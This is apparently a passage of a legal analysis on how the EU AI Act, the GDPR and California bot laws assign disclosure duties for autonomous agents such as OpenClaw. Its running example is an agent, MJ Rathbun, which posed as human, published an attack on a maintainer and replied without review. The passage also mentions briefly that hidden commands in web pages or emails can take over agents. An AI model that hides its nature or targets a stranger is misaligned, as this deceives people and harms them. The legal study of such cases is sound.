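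Legislators evidently think that somebody who releases an open-source system can be a provider. The AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. According to its recitals, providers' corrective measures should be reasonable given how they distribute a system, "such as open-source releases". That rules out blanket immunity for open-source developers, but it doesn't help decide which releases are commercial.

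A provider also puts a system into service by supplying it "for first use directly to the deployer", and this part of the definition does not mention commercial activity. Suppose a Belgian accounting firm downloads OpenClaw to answer its mail. The firm is a deployer, so the foundation has arguably put a system into service. If one of the firm's accountants downloads the same file for personal use at home, there is no deployer, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The foundation could then be a provider for the firm but not for the accountant. A court might also doubt that putting software on a public website counts as supplying it "directly" to anyone.

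### Disclosure in OpenClaw's default files

If the foundation is a provider, its defaults matter because the Commission expects providers to instruct an agent to disclose that it is an AI and to build disclosure into its architecture. OpenClaw's standard set-up includes two text files that shape how an agent behaves towards other people. SOUL.md covers personality, and AGENTS.md covers working rules.

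As of November 2026, neither template instructs the agent to tell anyone that it is AI. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* still opens with the line about not being a chatbot. It asks the agent to speak as itself in group chats, unless the user wants it to post on their behalf. The *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent send any message, email or post the user has asked for, but requires it to ask before taking public actions the user did not request. Its "React Like a Human" section gives advice on using emoji.

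An official copy of SOUL.md from July 2026 was more cautious, with the rules "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" and "You're not the user's voice". The later wording is clearer about who should speak for whom, but it explicitly allows the agent to write as its user. Neither version covers what the recipient should know. An agent that speaks "as itself" under a human-sounding name, as MJ Rathbun did, could follow the November template exactly without disclosing that it is an AI.

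The project also encourages people to rewrite the personality file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers a prompt that tells the agent to revise its own file and "delete every rule that sounds corporate", including anything that could appear in an employee handbook. An agent following that prompt could easily delete a rule about labelling emails. The guide does recommend keeping operating rules in AGENTS.md, so a labelling rule would be safer there if the foundation ever added one.

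Writing the rule into a file would only partly ensure compliance. In its documentation, OpenClaw describes the safety guardrails in its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) as advisory. For hard enforcement, it recommends controls such as tool restrictions and required approvals, but adds that operators can disable these by design, as is normal for software people run on their own machines. A compliant default from the foundation would therefore bind only the operators who kept it.

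The launch post does not mention disclosure to strangers either, though the foundation has convened a council on agent identity that might be a good place to work on it. The post promises an agent that answers "to you and you alone", under the slogan "Your agent, your machine, your rules". A lawyer for the foundation might quote the slogan to argue that the operator is responsible.

### The company behind the model

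MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies. Each company was probably the provider of a model under the Act, but the first two paragraphs of Article 50 bind providers of AI systems. According to the Act's recitals, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In paragraph 27 of the Guidelines, the Commission accepts that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and only encourages their developers to help with disclosure and marking.

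This makes practical sense because a company that sells access to a model receives and returns text, and doesn't control the software that sends the email. It often can't tell whether the model's output will end up in an email to a stranger, in the operator's notes or in another program. The company could train the model to identify itself as an AI when it writes to people, which would help many operators at once, but it couldn't guarantee a label at the top of every message. Nannini and colleagues treat the model and the agent as separate objects of regulation, whose providers may be different companies with different duties.

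The answer changes when one company supplies both the model and the agent software. Claude Code, for instance, runs on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic is the provider of that system, even when a hobbyist runs it on a home computer, and according to the Guidelines it may meet its duties partly through measures built into the model. If the hobbyist instead connects Anthropic's model to OpenClaw, there may be no outside provider.

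OpenAI is a difficult case because it sells models that people use with OpenClaw, employs the person who makes OpenClaw's technical decisions and helps to fund its foundation. The argument that OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent software is weak at present, because the operator chooses the model, OpenClaw works with other companies' models, and the assistant carries a different name. The argument would be much stronger if OpenAI released an OpenClaw-based agent under its own brand.

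The developers of the most powerful models also have to mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks. The Commission suggests that this may include measures for identifying AI interactions "where appropriate". That could lead a model company to build in disclosure even if Article 50 does not apply to it, but the company would have a lot of discretion, and there is no guarantee that any particular stranger would receive a notice.

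### Does the hobbyist develop an AI system?

OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents for its own staff. One of them, Androidclaw, answers questions in chat channels, finds the causes of faults and publishes code changes, according to an employee quoted by Lin. A company that built such an agent in the Union would probably be its provider, because the Commission gives, as an example of a provider, an organisation that develops an interactive system in-house and puts it into service for its own use. A hobbyist does something similar on a smaller scale. Whether the hobbyist is also a provider depends first on the meaning of "develops", which the Act does not define.

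Most hobbyists fall between two examples in the Guidelines, since they change a lot about how an agent behaves but do not train anything. In the first, a customer uses a finished application without modifying it and has plainly developed nothing. In the second, a company modifies another provider's generative system, for example with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name. The Commission regards that company as the provider of a new system, while the original provider remains responsible for the original system.

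- *Choosing a model.* OpenClaw leaves this choice to the operator, so making it looks like ordinary set-up. If the framework is only a component, however, this is the step that creates the system.
- *Writing a personality file.* The template invites the user and the agent to change it, and it is hard to see how accepting that invitation creates a new system. The text can still turn a private assistant into something that argues with strangers.
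- *Adding tools.* Installing an existing email tool is probably still configuration. Writing a new tool, or a program that finds people and contacts them, is much closer to development.
- *Writing the framework.* Somebody who codes their own loop around a model has developed an AI system on any reading.

The Act's concept of "substantial modification" might help determine when changing an agent makes someone its provider. It covers changes that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The concept belongs to the rules on high-risk systems, and nobody carries out such an assessment for an ordinary assistant. By analogy, though, one could ask whether the maintainers planned for a change. Under that test, editing SOUL.md does not make anyone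 a provider, but turning OpenClaw into a tool for mass-producing product reviews might.

The foundation's possible defences have opposite effects on the hobbyist. If OpenClaw is only a component, no AI system existed until the hobbyist connected a model to it, so it is fairly natural to say that the hobbyist developed one. The Act has a term, "downstream provider", for a provider whose system integrates a model that another company supplies under a contract. But if OpenClaw is a finished system that the foundation supplies outside any commercial activity, the hobbyist has only installed and adjusted it, and the agent could have no provider.

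### Own name and own use

A provider must act under its own name or trademark. This test is easy to apply when an agent writes from its operator's email account, because the recipient sees the operator's name. It is harder to apply to MJ Rathbun, because the operator stayed anonymous, the agent used an invented name, and one of its blog posts credited OpenClaw. On a strict reading, the operator put nothing into service under their own name.

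A court would probably try to stop a person from avoiding a transparency duty by hiding their identity, since that result would be perverse. It could treat the name the operator chose for the agent as the operator's own, much as a company's brand can differ from its registered name. But this reading stretches the text a little, and the requirement fits companies with products much better than it fits a person with a pseudonymous bot.

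The larger difficulty is "putting into service", which under the Act includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. On its face, this covers the hobbyist. The definition doesn't mention commercial activity, although the legislators included that condition in the definition of "making available on the market". A provider can also be a natural person. And the personal-use exclusion removes only the duties of deployers, not those of providers, as the Commission stresses in paragraph 20 of the Guidelines.

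The contrary reading is that "own use" means use as a deployer. A company that builds and runs a chatbot is both provider and deployer, and the words "or for own use" may exist only to stop it from claiming that it never supplied the chatbot to anyone. A hobbyist whose use is purely personal is not a deployer, so on this reading they would not be supplying the system for "own use". The Commission's example of own use involves "a company or another organisation". In its example for paragraph 20, the provider makes image software and the private user is a customer who creates a Christmas card. Neither example shows whether a private person can be both provider and user.

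The consequences also count against treating every hobbyist as a provider. Providers have to mark synthetic text, make a tool available for detecting the marks, and make their notices accessible to people with disabilities. It would be odd to demand this of a teenager who has followed an installation guide. If installing OpenClaw were enough to make someone a provider, the foundation's figure of 4.5 million new agents a week would mean an enormous number of new providers, at least among users in the Union, and Parliament and the Council can hardly have intended that.

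The best argument for treating the hobbyist who operates the agent as its provider is that only the hobbyist both chooses its accounts and decides whether it may write to strangers without approval. If lawmakers have to pick one person who could have made MJ Rathbun disclose what it was, they should pick the operator. But this control would be a better reason to give operators a simple duty of their own than to stretch the word "provider" to cover them.

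Someone who installs OpenClaw and edits its files is probably not a provider. Someone who writes their own agent and runs it in the Union has only one good argument against being a provider, the one about own use. MJ Rathbun's operator seems closer to the installer. They gave the agent its own accounts, a schedule and a personality, but nothing in their statement suggests that they built new software.

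Operators might instead claim the Act's exclusion for systems that somebody develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. MJ Rathbun's operator described the project as a "social experiment", but calling a project an experiment afterwards doesn't make it research. The Commission's example of excluded research is a study of whether people can tell AI systems from humans in conversation, which a notice would defeat. The exclusion ends when the same system also serves another purpose, so an agent that submits working code to real projects and publishes a blog would have trouble meeting the "sole purpose" condition.

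### What regulators and scholars have said

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned about OpenClaw on 12 February 2026. Most of the warning concerns security, citing findings that about a fifth of the available plug-ins contained malware and that hidden commands in websites or emails could take over an agent. But Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor grote beveiligingsrisico's bij AI-agents* reports that the authority also wants the EU to clarify that autonomous agents fall under the AI Act, so that regulators can keep unsafe ones off the market. According to PPC Land, the request reflects legal ambiguity about open-source agents that run locally.

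The authority added that both the developer and the user must still limit risks in advance when development is open source. That comes close to saying both are responsible, but the remark follows a reminder about data protection law, which has its own rules on who is responsible. We therefore can't infer from it whom the authority would call a provider under the AI Act.

In April, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts answered questions from members of parliament about the same kind of agent. Aerdts (2026) wrote that when an AI system can independently send emails or post comments online, its provider must make sure people know they are in contact with an AI. Aerdts also warned that such assistants can make it unclear who is responsible for what they do, but did not say who the provider of an assistant like OpenClaw is, which an operator or maintainer would need to know.

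The Commission has since met part of the Dutch authority's request by confirming in paragraph 31 of the Guidelines that Article 50(1) covers agents. But the Guidelines don't discuss a private person who assembles an agent. The AI Omnibus didn't settle the matter either, because it added definitions for smaller companies to Article 3 but none for agents.

Legal scholars have mostly written about businesses. Nannini and colleagues, whose paper came out before the Guidelines, report that earlier scholarship found the Act's assumption of fixed roles holds less well when systems adapt and delegate tasks. They advise providers of agent systems, not providers of the models, and note that a system's deployer may also be its provider. This supports holding a company responsible for an agent it builds for itself, but leaves open what happens when the person who built the agent is not a deployer either.

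### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Strongest argument for | Strongest argument against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's foundation | It supplies a nearly complete assistant under its own name, with paid staff and corporate backing | The software infers nothing without a model, and free supply by a non-profit may not be a commercial activity |
| The model company | It can influence what every agent using its model writes | Article 50 binds providers of systems, and the company supplies only a model |
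| The hobbyist | They assemble the agent for their own use and control whom it contacts | Configuring software may not be development, and "own use" may mean use by a deployer |

If none of them qualifies as a provider, nobody has to design the agent to disclose that it is an AI, name the person it acts for or mark its text. Article 50(1) and (2) would then give a stranger who receives its emails no more protection than Shambaugh had in February. The only other duty likely to matter would be Article 50(4)'s duty to label deepfakes and certain published texts, which binds the operator only if the operator is a deployer.

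## Does running an agent as a hobby exempt its operator?

A person who runs an agent as a hobby is usually exempt from the AI Act's obligations for deployers. Under Article 2(10), these obligations do not apply to natural persons who use AI "in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity". The Act's definition of a deployer has a similar exception, so a hobbyist does not count as one.

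The exclusion in Article 2(10) includes the word "purely", but the definition of a deployer does not. If a court decided that an agent which argues with strangers is a personal project but not a purely personal one, Article 2(10) would not protect its operator. The operator could still argue that they don't meet the definition of a deployer and so have no duties as one. In a footnote to its Guidelines, the European Commission treats the two provisions as covering the same users. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the stricter or the looser wording should prevail.

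The hobby exemption makes no difference for most emails, code submissions and replies, because Article 50(1) binds providers and not deployers. It matters mainly when an agent publishes a deepfake or a text on a matter of public interest, which a deployer would have to label under Article 50(4). MJ Rathbun's post about Shambaugh was arguably such a text.

### When a hobby becomes professional

Under paragraph 19 of the Commission's Guidelines, an activity can be professional if the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it or is "otherwise involved in a professional, business, trade, occupational or freelance activity". The second condition doesn't depend on income, so an unpaid project can be professional if it is part of somebody's work.

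The activity must also be "purely personal", which the Commission takes to mean that the person acts in a personal as well as a non-professional capacity. It's unclear how much this adds to the non-professional requirement. It matters most clearly when someone uses AI on behalf of a professional deployer, or under its authority, because the use then falls under that deployer's transparency duties.

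Having little control over an agent doesn't stop its operator from being a deployer. Under paragraph 12, authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, and doesn't require technical control. Someone who gives an agent a goal and tells it not to ask questions has still decided what to use it for and how.

The test does not depend on how many strangers an agent contacts or how much it harms them. An agent that writes to ten thousand people for its operator's amusement would count as personal, even though one that writes to two possible clients would count as professional. This is a reasonable way to spare ordinary people from regulation, but it has little to do with whether recipients need to know they are dealing with an AI.

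### Providers do not get the exemption

The exclusion removes only deployers' duties, so a hobbyist who counts as the provider of an agent they built must still comply with Article 50(1) and (2), even if they run it for purely private reasons. The European Commission's answers to common questions are less careful, describing personal use as "excluded from the scope of the AI Act". A hobbyist who read only that page could easily conclude that the Act doesn't apply to them.

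A hobbyist who writes their own agent may have to make it say it is an AI in a harmless email to a maintainer, but doesn't have to put a visible label on a public essay attacking the same maintainer. A hobbyist who installs OpenClaw and changes a few settings probably has neither duty. An operator's duties therefore increase with how much of the agent they built. That makes sense for companies that sell software, but it is a poor guide to how a private person's agent will treat strangers.

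### The Commission's deepfake example

The Guidelines list three examples of excluded personal use: making deepfakes of household members, generating text such as homework, and making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. The third example has no limit on whom the deepfake shows or how many people see it. Read naturally, it covers a realistic fake video of a neighbour posted publicly for fun.

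If a private person's deepfake video counts as personal use, it is hard to see why an unpaid operator's blog would not. Both involve publishing something about a person who never agreed to it, and a convincing video is probably more likely to mislead people than an essay. The Commission also expects such videos to reach large audiences. In paragraph 17, it says that if a broadcaster shows a private person's deepfake on television, other rules may require the broadcaster to label it.

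The Commission gives no reasons for the example. It may have wanted to keep national authorities from pursuing large numbers of people over joke videos, which would be reasonable. But Article 50(4) is meant to protect viewers from deception, and a fake video can deceive them just as much when its maker earns nothing from it.

### The household exemption in data protection law

EU data protection law has a similar exemption, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted much more narrowly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of information about identifiable people, but it exempts a "purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that without this exemption, a plain reading of the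 GDPR would suggest that everyone breaks it all the time by emailing friends about each other.

The CJEU first dealt with such an exemption in 2003, under an earlier directive from 1995. Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, had made web pages for parishioners on her home computer. The pages described 18 colleagues in mildly humorous terms and mentioned that one had injured her foot. She was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450), according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003). The Court held that the pages weren't purely personal. In a passage quoted by Out-Law News, it limited the exemption to private or family life, which "clearly" did not include publishing data to "an indefinite number of people".

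František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after unknown people had attacked his family for several years and repeatedly broken their windows. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. Two nights after he installed it, somebody shot out a window with a catapult, and the recording identified two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful, and the office found that Ryneš had broken the law.

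In its 2014 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, the CJEU interpreted the exemption narrowly because it limits the protection of a fundamental right and because the directive exempts only "purely" personal activity. Ryneš's camera partly covered a public space and was therefore "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner. The exemption didn't apply even though only Ryneš could see the recordings and he only wanted to protect his home and family.

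Neither case involved approaching strangers, but a later one did. In *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland had taken notes about people they met while preaching from door to door. The CJEU held that this wasn't purely personal either, even though religious freedom protected the preaching. The activity was again directed outwards, because the preachers were trying to reach people outside their own faith, and they passed some of the data to their congregations.

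All three judgments concern the 1995 directive, but the reasoning in Lindqvist also applies to the GDPR's household exemption, according to lawyer Thomas Helbing's note on the case, *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*. If so, an agent's public blog post about a named maintainer is clearly outside the exemption, because anyone can read it.

Emails are harder to classify. In Ryneš, the Court accepted that correspondence is purely personal even if it incidentally concerns other people's private lives. An agent that writes one letter to an author its operator admires is probably handling correspondence. An agent that searches for strangers, keeps notes on them in its memory and writes to each in turn is much more like the preachers. A hobbyist could also cite the GDPR's preamble, which mentions "social networking" where the old directive did not. That might help if the agent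 posts to a closed group of friends, but it's a weak argument if the agent comments on a public software project.

### Can acting on strangers be purely personal?

A court could interpret the AI Act's exclusion in the same way, so that an agent directed at strangers is never purely personal. The best argument for this is that Article 2(10) also contains the word "purely". The CJEU had relied on that word in Ryneš and again in the Jehovah's Witnesses case, years before legislators adopted the AI Act. The word also has very little effect under the Commission's interpretation.

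The purpose of Article 50 also supports a narrow reading of the exemption. Labels are meant for people who come across AI output, most of whom are outside the operator's private life. The Act also aims at a high level of protection for fundamental rights, and the Court gave much the same reason for its narrow approach in Ryneš.

However, the GDPR pairs "personal" with "household", which suggests a line between private life and the outside world, while the AI Act pairs it with "non-professional", which suggests a line between leisure and work. Many hobbies, such as amateur football, are non-professional even though they take place in public among strangers.

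The Court was also limiting an exception to an established right to data protection, and it's less clear that people have a comparable right to know that an AI wrote what they read. The definition of a deployer doesn't include the word "purely". A duty to label what private people publish restricts their speech, so it would be reasonable to expect legislators to impose it in clear words.

Even under the GDPR, the exemption for "personal or household" activity depends on whether the activity reaches beyond the operator's private sphere, not merely on whether a stranger is involved. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the CJEU repeated that the phrase describes the activity of the person who processes the data, not that of the person whose data it is.

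The Commission's broad reading of the exclusion seems more likely to prevail, mainly because of the definition of a deployer and the word "non-professional". The narrower reading is also defensible, and a court might favour it if the facts were bad enough. Until a court rules, national authorities will probably follow the Guidelines, so a hobbyist can publish unlabelled AI text with little legal risk under the AI Act. The GDPR may still apply to them.

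### What data protection law would make an operator say

If the household exemption doesn't apply, the operator is probably a controller, the person who determines why and how somebody's data is processed. The agent's autonomy is no defence. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, confirmed this in February 2026. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office makes the same point in *Data protection and privacy risks*.

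Spain's AEPD and the Dutch data protection authority were both mainly addressing organisations. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) expressly leaves out domestic use, but adds that such use may also have compliance implications. According to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*, the Dutch authority's warning about OpenClaw holds individual users as well as organisations responsible for complying with the GDPR, even if their software is open source.

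A controller has to give people certain information. Under the 1995 directive, a controller who obtained someone's data from a source other than that person had to identify themselves to the person and explain why they were processing the data. Where fairness required it, the controller also had to disclose who would receive the data and explain the person's rights to access and correct it. The Czech office faulted Ryneš partly for not telling passers-by who was recording them and why.

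Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR keep these core duties and add to them. Under Article 14, which covers data collected from sources other than the person, the controller must also give its contact details and the source of the data. If the controller uses the data to write to the person, it must provide this information no later than the first message.

Suppose an agent finds a maintainer's email address and past work online, stores them and sends an email. If the GDPR applies, the operator should use that email to give their name and contact details, and to explain what they are doing with the data and where the agent got it. This would amount to principal disclosure, and the GDPR is a much firmer legal basis for it than the Commission's view in paragraph 31 of the Guidelines that agents must name whoever they act for.

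But the GDPR doesn't generally require operators to disclose that an agent is an AI. It requires notice of some fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, but an ordinary email isn't such a decision. The European Commission notes in paragraph 52 that Article 50(1) has a different purpose from data protection law's duties to inform and doesn't affect them. A stranger might need the GDPR to learn who is behind an agent and the AI Act to learn that it is an agent. Knowing who was behind the agent would have been more useful to Shambaugh.

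Operators don't have to inform people if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, which covers 2026 guidelines by the EU's data protection board, reports that this exception can apply to web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. It might help an operator whose agent reads thousands of public profiles and contacts nobody, but it would be hard to justify when the agent is already writing to the person, since adding a few lines to an email takes very little effort.

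An operator whose agent publishes opinions could also invoke freedom of expression. The GDPR requires member states to balance this freedom against data protection and to lift some rules for academic, artistic or literary expression. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation*, member states strike this balance based on their own traditions, so the same critical post could carry different duties in different countries.

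An activity outside the household exemption can still be lawful under the GDPR. In Ryneš, the Court noted that protecting one's family and property can be a legitimate interest. Curiosity about what an agent will do seems a weaker reason to process a stranger's data, but it may still be a legitimate one.

### Calling it an experiment

MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a "social experiment", but Article 2(6) of the AI Act, the research exclusion, requires the system to have been "specifically developed" for research as well as meeting the "sole purpose" condition. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant. The operator could argue that their combination of files, accounts and models was a new system built for the experiment. But they would then be admitting that they developed an AI system, which is the main thing a hobbyist would want to deny if the research argument failed and an authority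 tried to treat them as a provider.

Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but the Commission points out that this doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that submits code to a widely used library is operating in real-world conditions.

A serious study could still qualify for the AI Act's research exclusion. If an academic built an agent solely to measure how maintainers respond to code when they don't know that an AI wrote it, Article 50(1) and (2) would not cover the agent. The maintainers would then have to rely on research ethics standards and data protection law, which the exclusion leaves in place. The operator might therefore still have to tell people who was responsible for the agent's use of their data.

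### Five operators

Someone who runs an agent purely as a hobby, earning nothing from it and not using it for work, has no deployer duties under the Commission's test, even if the agent publishes political essays every day. The amount of time or money they spend on it doesn't change this. The GDPR may still apply once the agent writes publicly about identifiable people.

A freelance programmer might have an agent contribute to open-source projects under their name to build a record that impresses potential clients. Nobody pays for the contributions, but they serve a freelance business, so the activity is professional. A student hoping to find work one day is harder to classify. The Commission treats homework as personal, and a student's portfolio could be either further study or the start of a trade. I'm inclined to draw the line where the student starts offering services to clients.

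The same freelancer may also use the agent to plan holidays or argue about films, and those uses remain personal. The exclusion applies to activities, so the agent may need to label its professional posts but not its personal ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act doesn't adequately address privacy when agents work across personal and professional contexts. Labelling has a similar problem, so an operator who uses one agent for both would do best to label everything.

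An operator might earn money from an agent's popularity through sponsorship or by holding a crypto token linked to the agent. Monthly sponsorship is a regular economic benefit, so the activity is professional. A single donation probably isn't enough. The Guidelines don't specify whether "benefit" means income or profit, which matters if donations only cover the cost of the model.

Payments to the operator from every trade of a token look like regular income. If strangers launched the token and the operator neither sells any nor receives fees, it's hard to identify any benefit. An operator could also start as a hobbyist and become a deployer when the agent attracts attention, perhaps because it has behaved badly.

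An employee who experiments with an agent at home out of curiosity, using their own accounts, is a hobbyist even if they work in software. If their employer asked them to test the agent, the employer is the deployer. Under paragraph 14 of the Guidelines, employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers, regardless of where they work.

It is less clear who the deployer is when an employee secretly uses a home agent for work, for example to publish articles on the company's blog. The employee could well be the deployer, because they chose to deploy the agent for an occupational activity. The employer may lack the authority that makes someone a deployer, since it never decided to deploy the agent.

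A volunteer might use an agent to publish articles for a local environmental association. The personal-use exclusion protects only natural persons, so the association can't rely on it, however small or poor it is. If the volunteer works under the association's responsibility and control, the association is the deployer and must label the articles where Article 50(4) requires it. If the volunteer set up the agent without telling anyone, the association has a good argument that it didn't deploy the agent. The volunteer could then claim to be acting personally, although writing in the association's name would weaken that claim.

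Data protection law is stricter with volunteers. Lindqvist was a volunteer, and she was herself responsible for her web pages. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court held that a community can be a controller jointly with its preachers if it organises, coordinates and encourages their work. The community needs neither access to the data nor written instructions to its members, according to *CJEU Case C-25/17*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). An association that encourages volunteers to contact the public could therefore share responsibility for data their agents collect, even if it has never seen the data.

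## Do US bot-disclosure laws apply to agents with no commercial or electoral aim?

With a few exceptions, US bot-disclosure laws don't apply to agents with no commercial or electoral aim. Most apply only when somebody uses a bot to sell something or win votes, and an agent that submits code, reviews books or argues with strangers usually does neither. The US laws rarely exempt hobbyists as such, whereas under the EU's AI Act hobbyists can be exempt from a deployer's duties because their activity is personal.

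Congress has passed no general bot-disclosure law, so the rules come mainly from the states. The best known is California's BOT Act (SB 1001), passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019.

### What the BOT Act prohibits

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a person breaks the law only if all of these elements are present:

- They use a bot, meaning an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person.
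- The bot communicates or interacts with another person in California online, which means on a public-facing website, web application or digital application.
- They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
- They do so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

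Somebody who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the Act. The Act is therefore closer to a ban on one kind of fraud, with disclosure as a defence, than to a general duty to disclose. The disclosure also doesn't have to include whom the bot works for.

The Act applies to individuals as well as companies and has no exception for personal use. MJ Rathbun's account was probably a bot under this definition, since its operator says they contributed only messages of five or ten words. Hardly any account would be a bot if everything an agent posts were "the result of a person" because a person set it up, as the operator could argue.

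An agent that shares its operator's account is more likely to fall outside the disclosure requirement. If the operator personally writes a third of the posts, it's hard to say that substantially all of them come from software. This gap is unfortunate because people have the most reason to expect a human when the account belongs to one.

The intent to mislead must belong to the person who uses the bot. If an agent starts posing as a human without being told to, its operator may not have intended to mislead anyone. The personality file that MJ Rathbun's operator published didn't mention disclosure, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent from it. An operator who noticed the pretence and let it continue would have a weaker defence.

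### The threshold of 10 million users

The Act includes a threshold of 10 million unique US visitors a month, but the threshold doesn't limit the ban. Some summaries, including Blum's (2018) *California kicks bots off of social media*, wrongly say the Act covers only sites that large.

The Act's size threshold is part of its definition of "online platform". Outside the definitions, that term appears only once, where the Act says it imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms". The ban itself uses the word "online", which covers any public-facing site regardless of size, so the Act applies to agents on a small gardening forum as well as those on Facebook.

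The threshold makes little difference even to platforms. A forum with 50,000 monthly visitors is too small for the exemption, but the ban only applies to people who use bots, and hosting somebody else's bot isn't obviously using it. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, which gave platforms duties for which a size limit would make sense. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), the bill once required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly and send the Attorney General regular reports.

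Blum's mistake is understandable, since a legislative committee made a similar one. A 2025 Assembly analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), describes existing law as defining a bot as an account "on an online platform". The enacted definition doesn't include that phrase. If it did, the threshold would limit the ban.

### Does the Act cover private email?

The Act doesn't mention email. It defines "online" as "appearing on" a public-facing website or application, including a social network or publication, and a message in a private inbox doesn't appear anywhere public. A prosecutor could argue that "public-facing" describes the application, not the message. Anyone can open a webmail account, so a message sent through one arguably appears on a public-facing application.

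The narrower reading seems better for ordinary email. The prosecutor's reading would make the law depend on whether the recipient opened the message in a browser or in a private mail program, which is hard to justify. The Act is more likely to cover direct messages on a social network, because it names social networks and the sender and recipient are both using one. It probably doesn't cover an agent that emails strangers, even if the agent is selling something, but this is far from certain.

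### Code, services and votes

An agent that submits code to a public project communicates online, so the Act could apply if the maintainer is in California. But the operator would also have to deceive the maintainer about the content in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote, and a free contribution normally does neither. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh fell outside the Act for the same reason, even if its profile was misleading.

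Even a freelancer who uses an agent's contributions to impress future clients is probably outside the BOT Act, because the link between misleading a maintainer today and selling services to someone else next year seems too remote. The EU's AI Act would treat the same activity as professional.

The law could easily cover an agent that sells services. Suppose an agent finds small businesses with broken websites, contacts them on a social network as "Dana, a web developer with ten years' experience", and offers repairs for $200. The operator wants a sale, the invented developer is good evidence of intent to mislead, and the message contains a false claim about experience.

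If the agent used a human name but truthfully described the repairs and the price, the operator could argue that they misled customers only about who was writing. The Act lists deception about identity and about content separately, so a court would have to take this argument seriously. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) also notes that the intent the Act requires may often be hard to prove.

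California's bot-disclosure law can apply to an agent that tries to influence an election, even if no money is involved. If a hobbyist's agent posts as a made-up retired teacher in Fresno who has decided to vote against a ballot measure, the hobbyist has probably broken the law without earning or spending anything. The agent could pose as the same teacher to lobby the city council over a zoning decision without breaking that law, because councillors don't cast that vote in an election.

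### AB 410 would have removed the required aim

In February 2025, Assembly Member Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have extended the BOT Act to bots with any aim. The final version, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), placed the duty on a person who uses a bot to "autonomously communicate with another". That person would have had to ensure that the bot:

- disclosed that it was a bot and not a human when it first communicated with somebody
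- truthfully answered any later question about this
- did not try to mislead anyone about it

The bill would also have changed the definition of a bot to cover online accounts and applications that people could reasonably mistake for a human, if generative AI produced substantially all of their posts or actions. Adding "application" might have extended the definition to an agent that shares its operator's account, since AI generates all of the agent's output even if a person writes some of the account's posts.

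MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have been liable under AB 410 for the comments on GitHub. The agent replied without human review, and a reasonable person could have mistaken a "Scientific Coder & Crustacean Enthusiast" for a human. The bill would not have covered Ember if its human did review and post the comment, because legislators had amended it to exempt bots with some human oversight.

The bill would still have left some strangers without a notice. It kept the old definition of "online", so people could still have argued about whether it covered email. It's also unclear whether publishing a blog post counts as communicating with each reader. The bill would not have required anyone to name the person behind a bot.

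The Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys and city prosecutors could have sued for an injunction or a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. The bill didn't specify how to count violations, but if each undisclosed first contact was one, the operator of an agent that approached 50 projects could have owed $50,000. Legislative analysts thought members of the public could probably also sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

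Few legislators voted against AB 410. It passed the Assembly's privacy committee 12 to 1, its appropriations committee 14 to 0 and the full Assembly 77 to 2. The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved it 13 to 0. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) lists Microsoft as a supporter and no known opponents, since the local campaign group Oakland Privacy had dropped its objection in April.

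The bill stopped at the Senate Appropriations Committee, which moved it to the suspense file, a list of bills awaiting a decision on cost, on 18 August 2025 and held it there on 29 August. Analysts had warned of "unknown, potentially significant" court costs, estimating about $10,500 for an eight-hour court day, but the state's Department of Justice expected no significant impact from this bill alone. Cost may have been the reason the committee held the bill, though a disclosure bill with a $1,000 penalty doesn't look especially expensive.

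AB 410 could still have advanced in 2026, the second year of the session, but CalMatters records no action after August 2025. The bill died when the session ended on 31 August 2026. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) lists more than a dozen AI bills that passed, including several on chatbots, but none that replaced AB 410.

### How other state laws compare

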